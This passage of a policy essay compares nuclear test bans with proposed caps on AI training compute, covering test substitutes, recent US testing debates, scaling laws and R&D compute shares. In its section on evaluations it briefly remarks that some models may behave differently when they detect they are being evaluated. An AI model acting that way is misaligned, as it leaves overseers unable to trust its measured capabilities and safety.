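Garwin's papers and the two studies agree, but they are not three independent opinions, because Garwin sat on both committees. They also all draw on test data that outsiders cannot check. However, no state is publicly known to have built a reliable thermonuclear weapon without testing, and that evidence does not depend on any committee.

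### A nuclear-armed world with no tests

Mian applies the argument about simple weapons to the most extreme case, asking what weapons would exist if no state had ever held a nuclear test.

The United States had a workable uranium bomb before Trinity, the first nuclear test. Mian argues that it would not have needed that test if it had decided against plutonium weapons. Other countries could have done the same. The Soviet Union's first test, in 1949, was of a plutonium bomb, but the historian David Holloway judges that Soviet physicists could have built a gun-type uranium bomb by 1951 even if they had never managed implosion. Later, better computers and instruments would have made it possible to build simple plutonium weapons without a test. Mian concludes that a world without nuclear tests might have had the same nuclear powers as ours and thousands of warheads.

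Thermonuclear weapons would probably not exist without tests. In October 1949 a committee of leading scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government on whether to develop one. They gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years and warned that it might take many tests. None of them endorsed developing the weapon, and some thought that nobody should even test one, because humanity would be better off without proof that it was feasible. The government developed it anyway.

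Mian is right about the uranium bombs, since the United States and South Africa built them without testing them first. His claim about plutonium weapons is more doubtful. He relies on the Academy's opinion that a state could now reproduce the Nagasaki bomb without testing, but the Academy based that opinion partly on information that governments had declassified since 1945. Much of that information came from programmes that had tested, so Mian's argument depends partly on tests that his scenario leaves out. Without Trinity and the tests that followed, a designer would not have known that any implosion weapon had ever worked.

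The arsenals would probably have been smaller too, at least for some decades. Gun-type weapons use much more uranium than implosion weapons, so the same factories would have produced fewer bombs. Many of those bombs would have been too heavy for early missiles.

The bombing of Hiroshima was not a test, but it showed every later government that a uranium bomb worked. South Africa's designers in the 1970s started from that knowledge. This weakens Mian's argument only slightly, because the Americans had finished their uranium bomb without that knowledge, before any nuclear explosion had taken place.

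A world with several nuclear powers and no tests is still believable, although it would probably have fewer and cruder weapons than Mian allows. That is enough to refute the claim that testing is necessary to build the bomb. But that world would have no thermonuclear weapons, which is a large exception. The 1952 thermonuclear test that Garwin worked on released almost 11 megatons, some 800 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

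Mian himself gives the exception less weight. He thinks bringing the test ban into force might not significantly constrain any state's weapons development, because both old and new nuclear powers expect to keep designing warheads without tests. The Academy's findings on India and Pakistan are evidence against this view. States may also expect to design new warheads without tests and still be unable to produce a new class of weapon that their governments can trust.

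### Three meanings of "necessary"

People who call a nuclear test necessary may mean that a state needs one to build its first weapon, to build a more advanced class of weapon, or to be confident that a weapon works. The evidence differs for each claim.

A state can build a simple first nuclear weapon without testing it. Skipping the test leaves some risk of failure, which is small for a gun-type uranium bomb and larger for an implosion weapon. Going without a test need not delay the weapon, and if the account of Pakistan's programme is right, Pakistan had a bomb ready years before it tested one. A test is therefore a weak chokepoint for a simple first weapon.

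A test is a strong chokepoint for boosted weapons and a stronger one for thermonuclear weapons. A state without test experience has no good way to avoid testing unless another state gives it a proven design. A state with test experience can maintain its existing weapons and make modifications that stay close to designs it has already tested, but it cannot confidently build designs that differ much from them.

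Whether confidence requires a test depends on who has to be confident. Fetter distinguishes a weapon's reliability, which is how often it would work, from the confidence that the people responsible for it have in it. Either can be high when the other is low. He even suggests that scientists might become more confident under a test ban, because no experiment could prove them wrong. Belief may be enough for deterrence, since a rival who thinks an untested bomb probably works has good reason to be careful.

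Political leaders may be harder to satisfy than their scientists. Fetter asked whether Iraq's military leaders would have accepted their scientists' word that a weapon would work or demanded a demonstration. He expected technically weaker countries such as Pakistan to be more likely to test than stronger ones such as Israel, and six years later Pakistan did test. Garwin doubted that "real organizations of real people" would have much confidence in a stockpile of untested implosion weapons, even though it is possible to build them. Governments do need confidence in their weapons, but how much they need varies and is not determined by physics.

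Governments also differed in how much they tested. Mian, citing the US Department of Energy, counts 1,026 American tests plus 28 held jointly with Britain, and 890 of these were for designing and developing weapons. Garwin says the United States typically ran about six tests for each new model of weapon, and reports that France ran about 22. France may have run more tests per model because it had less experience and a different standard of proof.

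Most American tests were done to develop better, or at least different, weapons. The United States designed a new warhead for nearly every new missile or bomb, though Fetter argues that it seldom had to. The MX missile could have carried warheads already developed for the Minuteman III. A test ban in the 1970s would have stopped much of this work but left the country nearly as able to destroy its enemies.

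### The step that every weapon needs

Every nuclear weapon, tested or not, needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A state can produce, buy or steal this material, but calculation cannot replace it. South Africa needed enriched uranium even though it could do without a test site. By 1992 Fetter thought that only the lack of weapons-grade material kept many countries from assembling reliable nuclear weapons, and that any country able to obtain it could probably build a bomb without testing.

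Another Academy committee, in a 1997 study that Mian quotes, considered a world that had eliminated all its nuclear warheads. It estimated that in a national emergency, the existing nuclear powers and probably a dozen or more other countries could produce a dozen simple fission weapons in as little as a few months. Mian adds that they would need to have the fissile material. Getting it would usually take far longer than a few months. He thinks that reducing the world's stocks of fissile material and ending its production would restrict nuclear weapons more than a test ban would.

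## What took the place of nuclear tests

The United States last set off a nuclear explosion in September 1992, yet it still relies on thousands of thermonuclear warheads. It can do so because other activities replaced testing, in two stages. After 1963 the nuclear powers moved most of their tests underground, which hindered weapon designers little. In the 1990s the five oldest nuclear powers stopped testing and turned to calculations and to experiments without a nuclear explosion. This second change was much harder, and experts still disagree about how well these methods can replace tests.

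### Moving the tests underground

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, which gave designers almost everything they wanted from a test. A warhead at the bottom of a shaft explodes much as it would in the air, and instruments nearby can record what happens. Designers mainly lost the ability to observe how an explosion affects ships, satellites or buildings in the open.

Countries could test even very large warheads underground. In 1971 the United States exploded one of almost five megatons nearly two kilometres beneath the Alaskan island of Amchitka. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after the treaty. The Soviet Union carried out 456 tests at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, before the site closed in 1991, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). France and China never signed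 the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The treaty restricted where a state could test, but location mattered little for designing weapons, so underground testing was a nearly complete substitute for the tests the treaty banned. A compute cap would have the same weakness if it covered one way of training a model but not another that worked about as well.

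During a testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961, the United States also secretly carried out more than 40 "hydronuclear" experiments, by Garwin's count. Each started a chain reaction that was supposed to release no more energy than two kilograms of high explosive. Their main purpose was to check that warheads were safe in accidents. Russia reports having carried out about 90 such experiments. They were very small nuclear tests, and the 1996 treaty forbids them too.

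Shrinking a test worked less well than moving it. The JASON scientists concluded that hydronuclear experiments, which have very small nuclear yields, would add little confidence in rebuilt warheads. To keep the yield that low, designers would have to change a warhead so much that they would learn little about the real one.

The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, setting off eight charges in the Arctic with a combined yield of 70 kilotons (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). Britain held its last test in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. After its last test, each country's designers had to learn what they could without nuclear explosions.

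### Studying an explosion in parts

In a modern thermonuclear warhead, chemical explosives squeeze a plutonium core, a boosted chain reaction begins, and its energy ignites the main fusion stage. Several permitted experiments cover parts of this sequence, but none covers all of it.

Garwin counts some 4,000 parts in a typical weapon, and technicians can test most of them directly, including the detonators and the batteries, without a nuclear explosion. They can also fly a missile with an inert warhead and record everything up to the moment when the chemical explosive would fire. In the 1990s the United States took apart eleven warheads of each type every year to look for damage.

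In hydrodynamic tests, designers rehearse only the part of the explosion that comes before the chain reaction. Technicians replace the plutonium with a material that cannot sustain a chain reaction and fire real explosives around it. Fine wires or optical fibres record when the moving metal reaches them, and very short X-ray pulses photograph the inside. Designers learn whether the metal moves inward at the right speed and keeps its shape.

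No stand-in behaves exactly like plutonium, so designers also do subcritical experiments, which use the real metal. Each fission in plutonium releases about three neutrons. In a subcritical experiment, on average fewer than one of the three causes another fission, so the reaction dies out. The experiments measure how plutonium responds to a shock from high explosive. They can also help show whether bits of its surface would mix with the fusion fuel and spoil the boosting. In the first two US experiments, in 1997, instruments sensitive enough to detect the energy of a milligram of high explosive found no fission energy.

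Laser fusion facilities can produce the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion in a very small space, which high explosive cannot do. The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at a target that holds a few millimetres of fusion fuel. In December 2022, fusion in one of these targets released about 3.15 megajoules, roughly the energy of three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT and more than the 2.05 megajoules that the lasers had delivered. These experiments let scientists measure how matter behaves in extreme conditions and how fusion fuel burns.

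Writing before the facility was finished, Garwin doubted its value for existing warheads. He thought only part of its work concerned them directly, and that much of that part would keep experts in practice in case testing resumed.

Computer simulation connects the separate results. The program divides a warhead into small cells and calculates, one brief step at a time, how the material in each cell moves and heats up. A perfect sphere might need 1,000 points along its radius, by Garwin's estimate. A weapon that is symmetrical around one axis, like an American football, might need a million points. If a part has warped or cracked, the weapon is no longer symmetrical and the calculation might need a billion.

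Judging an ageing warhead can therefore take far more computing than designing it did. American designers created much of the present arsenal on computers that did about ten million operations a second, according to the National Academy of Sciences. El Capitan, a supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, does more than 1.7 × 10¹⁸, over a hundred billion times as many.

### From measurements to certification

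None of these methods proves that a complete warhead will explode as intended. To assess a whole warhead, laboratories first simulate one that was exploded in a test decades ago and check whether the calculated yield and other readings match the recorded ones. Where they do not fully understand the physics, they may adjust the program until its results match the test data. They then use the program to simulate a stockpiled warhead in its present condition, with its aged or replaced parts.

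The American laboratories express the result as a margin and an uncertainty. For each stage of the explosion, they estimate how much energy it has to deliver for the next stage to work, how much it will deliver, and how wrong that estimate could be. Suppose a stage has to deliver 100 units and the laboratory calculates that it will deliver 130, with an uncertainty of 10. The margin is 30, three times the uncertainty, which is fairly comfortable. If ageing then reduces the output to 115 and a repair with a new material raises the uncertainty to 15, the margin only equals the uncertainty, and the laboratory would have to replace the part or go back to the old material.

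Every year, the directors of the three American weapons laboratories use this evidence to assess whether each type of warhead is still safe and reliable, and whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve a doubt. The government has never announced that a director asked for a test.

Simulation replaces further tests much better than it replaces a state's first ones, because it works best for designs close to those the state has already tested. A program that correctly reproduces a thousand explosions should predict a similar one well, but it deserves less trust for an unfamiliar design, because its errors may cancel out only in the familiar cases. The United States can compare its calculations with data from more than 1,000 tests. The Academy counts 715 for the Soviet Union, 215 for France and 45 each for Britain and China. North Korea has conducted six. A state that has never tested can buy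 fast computers and run unclassified programs, but it has no nuclear explosion of its own to compare with the results.

Garwin adds that computation cannot make a weapon work if it would otherwise fail. He describes custodianship, a simpler way to keep old warheads reliable. A state would rebuild the critical parts to their original specifications on a fixed schedule, whether or not they showed damage. The warhead would stay the same as the one the state tested, so the state would have less to prove by simulation. According to the Academy, Russia already does something similar and remanufactures its weapons about every ten years.

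Custodianship can be expensive, and it works only if the factory can reproduce the old parts closely. Garwin warned against changing how parts are made if nobody can fully test them. His example was casting plutonium parts instead of rolling them, then using calculations to argue that the new parts are as good.

### What governments have built since they stopped testing

The boldest public claim comes from France's weapons establishment, which Mian quotes as saying that the warhead for the country's air-launched cruise missile is the first in the world to have been shown safe and reliable by simulation and laboratory testing. He also reports that a new French warhead for submarine-launched missiles was due to enter service in 2016.

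French designers did not test these finished warheads in a nuclear explosion, but they still relied on earlier nuclear tests. France used its last tests, in 1995 and 1996, partly to prove the general design that the warheads follow and to collect data for its simulations.

Since November 2015, American law has required the government to maintain and regularly exercise similar abilities, covering everything needed to design, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons. This includes building and flying prototypes and planning how to certify them without a nuclear explosion. The government must also pass skills on to younger designers, which has become urgent because someone who was 30 at the time of the last American test turned 64 in 2026. Mian wrote in 2016 that the programme apparently had no money yet.

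Two American warheads now in development rely on this approach. The W87-1, which is due to replace an older warhead on land-based missiles, is a modification of the W87, which the United States tested before 1992. In October 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration approved the first newly made plutonium core for the W87-1, and as of 2025 it expected to produce the first complete warheads in the early 2030s. The W93, for submarine missiles, is at an earlier stage, with production planned for the mid-2030s. The agency intends to base the W93's nuclear parts on designs that are already deployed or tested, and to certify the warhead without a nuclear explosion.

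In a 2013 review, the British government estimated that it would need 17 years to design, certify and produce a new warhead for a ballistic missile, even starting from a concept that its designers understood fairly well. A warhead for a cruise missile would take about 24 years. Without nuclear tests, the government expected the work to rely heavily on computer models and hydrodynamic trials. It is hard to know how much of the 17 years is due to the lack of tests, because the figure also includes ordinary engineering and production. The government thought a faster programme might be possible, but at high risk.

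Pakistan has fielded new weapons with much less test experience. Since its 1998 tests, it has deployed a battlefield missile with a range of 60 kilometres and cruise missiles slim enough to suggest smaller warheads. In 2015 the former head of its nuclear forces said that the country had chosen to develop a variety of short-range, low-yield weapons. Mian infers that Pakistan is confident it can build warheads that may differ significantly from the ones it tested. This is a reasonable inference about Pakistan's confidence, but nobody outside the programme knows how well the warheads would work.

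### What counts as a new weapon

Mian thinks established nuclear powers can keep developing new warheads under a test ban, which seems to contradict the Academy's view that even Russia could not do so with confidence. Much of this disagreement comes from what each means by "new".

Mian uses the term "new warhead" broadly, to include one with better reliability and a longer life, or one adapted to a different missile. He also quotes the scientific director of a Russian weapons laboratory, who lists creating new types of warhead among the laboratory's current tasks.

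The Academy uses "new" more narrowly, for weapons whose performance cannot be predicted from past tests. Its example is a Russian weapon with a yield of only 10 to 100 tons, thousands of which some members of Russia's weapons establishment had called for for battlefield use. The Academy thought that ordinary design methods would leave the yield in doubt, even though such a weapon might seem simple to design. By contrast, it described reducing the yield of a well-tested 300-ton weapon to 10 tons as a modification. A thermonuclear weapon with a new fission stage would also be new in the Academy's sense. Russia would have to test that stage together with the fusion stage, in explosions far too large to hide.

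In late 2019, the United States deployed the W76-2, a low-yield version of an existing submarine warhead, without a nuclear test. It was a new weapon in Mian's broad sense, since the navy had nothing like it on its missiles, but only a modification in the Academy's narrower sense, because the United States had thoroughly tested the original. A nuclear-powered X-ray laser, which American scientists worked on in the 1980s, would be new in either sense. Garwin did not think any state could develop one under a test ban.

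Mian and the Academy also judge success by different standards. Mian looks at what governments plan and expect to do, while the Academy asks whether those governments could trust the result. A laboratory director's promise of new types of warhead is good evidence that the laboratory wants to build them, but weak evidence that it can build them reliably without a test.

The evidence on the technical limit favours the Academy. Most of the untested warheads that governments have described in any detail stay close to designs they have tested. Pakistan may be an exception, but it has published very little. Mian is right that a test ban does not stop an experienced state from renewing its whole arsenal, but he underrates how much the ban still prevents. In 2014 a former director of Livermore reportedly wanted American laboratories to build prototypes of weapons that could burrow to deep targets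 or disable an enemy's communications with an electromagnetic pulse. A state could probably adapt a tested warhead for some such purposes, but the further it moved from the tested design, the less it could rely on the result.

### After the American announcement

On 30 October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to test American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, but he did not make clear whether he wanted nuclear explosions. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, and it constantly tests them without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant missile flight tests, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

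American officials have since justified the order by accusing Russia and China of testing in secret. The State Department accused Russia of low-yield tests in 2024. In February 2026 a senior official, Christopher Yeaw, said that instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion in China on 22 June 2020. He thought a large underground cavity had probably muffled it. Yeaw promised that the United States would return to testing on an equal basis, but ruled out explosions in the atmosphere like the huge thermonuclear test of 1952 (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*).

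The accusation against China remains unproven. China called it "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese test site. The organisation that monitors compliance with the 1996 treaty found nothing that looked like a nuclear test, but it can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more.

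In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a Senate committee that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions. That autumn the United States set off a large conventional explosion in a tunnel in Nevada. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the explosion was meant to help detect the kind of muffled nuclear test that China allegedly conducts. By October the administration was pressing for mutual visits to American and Chinese nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

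By mid-November 2026, no government had announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in 2017. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty's monitoring organisation, counts fewer than a dozen since the treaty opened for signature in 1996 (*Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, Floyd, 2026). In an autumn interview with Черненко, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, he still spoke of a global moratorium. He feared that a test by any major power would set off a "domino effect". Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency said in November that his country would respond in proportion if anyone tested.

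### How complete the substitutes are

If simulations and laboratory experiments replaced everything a nuclear test provides, a government would have no technical reason to test, but it could still have political ones. Yeaw and DiNanno both spoke of an "intolerable" American disadvantage, but they based it on what Russia and China were allegedly doing and did not point to an American warhead that might fail. The wish to resume testing is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the American substitutes.

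Yeaw argued that low-yield tests give knowledge to the states that conduct them, which is plausible. The Academy thought that an experienced state could use very small explosions to develop weapons with yields of about 10 tons, which it could not confidently do by permitted methods. If Russia or China has taken the political risk of testing in secret, that would suggest its designers still wanted something that substitutes for testing could not provide. But the Academy did not think such tests would put the United States at a disadvantage. If Russia used them to maintain its warheads, this would matter to American security only if the United States could not maintain its own without testing, and the Academy judged that it could.

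The Academy also listed what the United States might do with nuclear tests if it were free to hold them: make warheads safer, study the effects of explosions, explore new concepts and, occasionally, check a repair to an ageing weapon. Only the last use concerns whether the present arsenal works. Judging by this list, the substitutes for testing cover most of the maintenance, some of the improvement and little of the exploration.

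People have underestimated the substitutes for testing before. In the late 1970s, opponents of a test ban argued that the United States would need occasional full-scale tests to be sure that old and rebuilt warheads still worked, according to Mian, who cites the memoirs of Herbert York, the leader of the American side in the test-ban talks of 1979 and 1980. The United States has not run such a test since 1992 and still expresses confidence in its arsenal. That confidence is not proof, because the people who vouch for the warheads also run the programme that replaced testing, and no full explosion has checked their judgement in that time.

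The absence of an American nuclear test since October 2025 does not yet show that the laboratories have nothing left to learn from one. A test with proper instruments takes at least two years to prepare, so it could not have happened yet. The United States has had enough time to stage a simple test for political effect and has apparently chosen not to.

A return to testing would probably help America's rivals more than the United States. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reports that specialists expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. The Academy made a similar point in 2002. China has only 45 past tests to check its calculations against, and it could use new tests to make its warheads smaller and lighter, so that one missile could carry several.

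## Whether a training run tests a system or produces it

A government that stops testing gives up information about its warheads but keeps the warheads and the factories that make them, whereas a developer that stops doing large training runs gives up the models those runs would have produced. A ban on tests therefore achieves something quite different from a ban on large runs, even if tests and large runs are both hard to avoid.

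### Information and product

A nuclear test destroys the device and leaves its designers with instrument readings and radioactive debris. Factories build the warheads for the arsenal separately, each with its own uranium or plutonium. Some test devices could never have served as weapons. The device in the first large US thermonuclear test, in 1952, weighed more than 70 tons and needed refrigeration to keep its fuel liquid. American designers took about two more years to produce a version that an aircraft could carry. A small minority of tests were "peaceful" explosions, in which the blast itself was the purpose.

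A training run produces the model's weights, and nobody has to manufacture anything further. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about half an hour to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Running each copy requires chips, but far fewer than training did.

If weapon designers could perfectly predict the result of a test, they would have no technical reason to hold it. A developer who could perfectly predict a model's capabilities would still have to train it, because the developer needs the model itself to write programs and answer questions.

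A developer cannot avoid a training run by simulating it. A simulated nuclear explosion can replace a test, but not a bomb, because it releases no energy. A training run is already a computation, and a complete simulation of one would require at least as many operations and produce the same weights.

Calculations and partial experiments could replace nuclear tests because designers needed only information from the tests. That is not evidence that AI developers could do without large training runs, because a substitute for a training run has to produce a working model.

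### What each ban leaves in place

A test ban does not limit production. By common outside estimates, China roughly doubled its stockpile between 2019 and 2025, to about 600 warheads, without acknowledging any tests. A state can even build an untested design and accept the risk that it fails.

A state under a test ban can gamble that an untested weapon will work. A compute cap doesn't leave a developer that option, because without the training run it has no model unless it can get one by another route.

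Neither ban applies to existing systems. People could keep using today's models on monitored chips, though making sure the chips did nothing else would be a challenge, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Each extra warhead built under a test ban still requires fissile material and factory time, whereas a developer can copy a model permitted under a compute cap for almost nothing. The supply of chips is the only real limit on how many copies run at once. A cap would do nothing about a dangerous model that somebody had already trained, and it might do little about harms from using very large numbers of moderately capable models.

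### The work before the run

The argument for a cap depends on the run coming before the dangerous system exists. It does, almost by definition, because training produces the model. But the large run also comes after most of the research, and a cap on large runs alone would leave much of that research legal.

Researchers first test ideas about the model's design, data and training method on small models. They drop most of the ideas and test the rest on larger models, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. They also use existing models to write training data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds that companies train some models they never release.

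The small runs also let the developer forecast the large one. The forecast uses a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the compute used to train it. A common form is

L = E + A / C^b

L is the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text. C is the training compute, E is the loss that remains however much compute is added, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to their small runs. Suppose runs of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP end with losses 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 above E. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above E by a fifth, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP should end about 0.26 above E.

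These forecasts can be very good. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each of those smaller runs used at most 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the amount at which the MIRI draft would start to require approval. Particular skills were harder to forecast than the loss. On one task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better.

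A small training run is a better rehearsal for a large one than a subcritical experiment is for a nuclear test. The small run goes through the whole training process at a reduced scale, whereas the experiment leaves out the self-sustaining chain reaction that makes the weapon work. So a developer under a cap could probably learn more about the forbidden step than a weapon designer can under a test ban, but it still wouldn't have the model that the larger run would produce.

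### How much compute goes into experiments

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. The reports also mentioned $1 billion a year for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total for research and development to $5 billion.

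It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, the ones that directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced. The largest, for GPT-4.5, probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, 60,000 chips for 120 days would cost about $350 million. It put the total for all final runs at roughly $500 million, about a tenth of all research and development spending.

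The remaining nine-tenths went to experiments, basic research, data generation and models that OpenAI did not release. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu analyzed it in the same way.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
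| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

None of these shares is precise. The OpenAI total comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. About 40% of MiniMax's training figure rests on a guess about a single video model. Companies behind the frontier might spend less on experiments because they can learn what works from the leaders, but three companies are too few to tell. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai does not.

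The shares are also measured in dollars, while a cap would limit FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail or wait for somebody to debug them, so final runs probably make up more than a tenth of OpenAI's FLOP. Some of the other nine-tenths of the spending may have gone into large runs whose models OpenAI never released, and a cap would forbid those runs too.

Newer figures do not separate experiments from final runs, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's 2024 split still holds. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the rest for research and development. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic put at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 into training, research and its own use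 of its models.

If it roughly does, a developer under a cap could keep doing much of what it does now, though how much depends on the level of the cap. A rehearsal a tenth the size of Grok 4's training would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifty times the MIRI limit, so a cap that low would also stop the bigger experiments. A cap just below the frontier would stop hardly any of them.

A developer that had finished its experiments would also be ready to start the large run as soon as the cap ended or its government withdrew. A state can likewise prepare the shaft and the device for a nuclear test and then wait. But a state that breaks a test ban gets data and still has to build its weapons, whereas a developer that breaks a compute cap has the finished model a few months later.

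### The sense in which a run is a test

A large run does produce information. During the run, engineers compare the loss with the forecast. If the loss is higher, they look for a fault in the code, the data or the chips, and may go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the training program saves regularly. They also test checkpoints on problems, because the scaling law predicts little about particular skills. By the end they know whether their methods work at that scale, which helps them design the next model.

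Some runs turn out to be mainly tests. If a large model disappoints, the developer may keep the lessons and never release it.

Small experimental runs resemble nuclear tests more than the large run does. Researchers train a small model, measure it, discard it and use the result to decide what to build, much as weapon designers did with a prototype. If this comparison holds, a cap that allows only small runs would prevent developers from producing the large system but would still allow most of the testing.

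A checkpoint is also a working model, so halfway through a run the developer already has weights it can copy and use. A nuclear explosion has no equivalent. If inspectors examined the checkpoints, as the MIRI draft allows, any dangerous ability they found would belong to a model that already existed.

### Chips as centrifuges

A training run produces a system, so making fissile material might be a better comparison than testing a bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea in an appendix. Miners dig up uranium ore and process it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant then raises the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and both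 can lead to harmless or harmful products depending on how far somebody takes them.

Comparing chips to uranium is inexact because chips do not become part of the model. Sastry and colleagues therefore compare chips to centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas), data centres to enrichment plants, and data to the uranium.

This is why hardware matters. Inspectors watch enrichment capacity closely because it largely determines a state's breakout time, the least time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The time needed for a training run can be estimated similarly from the number of chips. A country with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. With 10,000, it would need about four years.

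Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also accept that part of the comparison. They think AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike, but they consider it fortunate that neither can be made without a scarce physical input.

Training stops resembling uranium enrichment once the first bomb or model exists. Each warhead needs its own uranium, so a state that wants a hundred bombs has to enrich about a hundred times as much as it would for one. Model weights can be copied, so a developer that wants a hundred copies of a model trains it only once. Limiting enrichment therefore limits the size of an arsenal as well as delaying the first bomb, while limiting training only delays the first copy.

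Sastry and colleagues consider the release of model weights a significant limitation of their analogy. Weights and information about nuclear weapons both spread easily, but a government with a bomb design still has to obtain fissile material, and history suggests that the design is often not enough. By contrast, someone with moderate expertise who downloads a model's weights can skip the expensive training.

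A FLOP count is also a poorer measure of danger than an enrichment level. Uranium for power reactors is usually enriched to between 3% and 5% and cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. Weapons-grade uranium is usually above 90%. The danger at each level depends on physics and does not change from year to year. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a general model has a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium.

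### Evaluations as the counterpart of nuclear tests

Another comparison treats training as production and evaluations as the tests. In an evaluation, a developer or an outside examiner gives a trained model a set of tasks, such as writing software, finding security flaws or answering questions about dangerous germs, and measures how well it does.

Evaluating a model serves the same purpose as testing a nuclear weapon. Both produce information about a system that already exists, and the system works just as well without them. A company can release an unevaluated model, just as the United States dropped an untested bomb on Hiroshima. Some evaluations resemble the safety tests that checked whether a warhead would explode in a fire.

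Evaluations are not a chokepoint for building a model, and banning them would be perverse because it would leave the developer with the same model and less knowledge of its dangers. A nuclear test ban does hold back weapons, because designers cannot trust an advanced design until they have seen it explode. AI developers also need some measurements to make progress, but they get a good deal of information from the loss during training.

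An evaluation is also cheap, and examiners can repeat it thousands of times on the same model without damaging it. Its result is less conclusive than a nuclear yield in one respect, because a model that fails at a task might still succeed with a better prompt or extra software tools. The examiners have therefore shown only the minimum it can do. Some models, unlike warheads, may also behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated.

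Evaluations would fit better into a release rule that barred developers from deploying a model until it had passed. That is nearly the opposite of a test ban, because it would require the test. Such a rule could limit what companies sell, but the weights would already exist, and somebody might steal them or use them in secret.

### Whether production is a better place for a limit

Supporters of a cap could accept that the nuclear-test comparison is wrong and think that this strengthens their case. A ban on producing weapons, if it holds, leaves a state with none, while a ban on testing leaves it with weapons that may well work. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, and enrichment has been a central concern of non-proliferation efforts. Klyman and Piliero are sceptical about copying nuclear policy, but they too think that a regime for AI might try to limit who can build the most advanced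 models, because preventing misuse or spread afterwards would be "next to impossible".

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for limiting production without banning it. It limited Iran to 5,060 working enrichment centrifuges, an enrichment level of 3.67% and a stock of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, in order to lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The agreement was a limited success, since the United States left it in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year.

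The MIRI draft has rough counterparts to two of those limits. Its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP resembles the limit on enrichment level, and its rule that clusters of more than 16 H100s must be in monitored facilities more loosely resembles the limit on centrifuges. Nothing in AI corresponds to the limit on the stock. Inspectors can weigh uranium and ship the excess abroad, but destroying most copies of a model achieves nothing if the owner keeps one.

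A limit on training is stronger than a test ban in one way, because while it holds, nobody can get the model by accepting a higher risk of failure, as a state can with an untested bomb. But it is also more fragile, because one successful evasion can undo it. If inspectors miss enough uranium for one bomb, the state needs as much again to build a second. A single missed training run could supply a model to everyone who obtains the file and has the chips to run it.

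A limit on production also has to cover every way of making the product. Nuclear inspectors watch both uranium enrichment plants and the plants that separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, because either material can be used in a bomb. If developers could make equally capable models without large training runs, a cap on those runs would have to be extended to the other methods.

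## Whether training is one separate step

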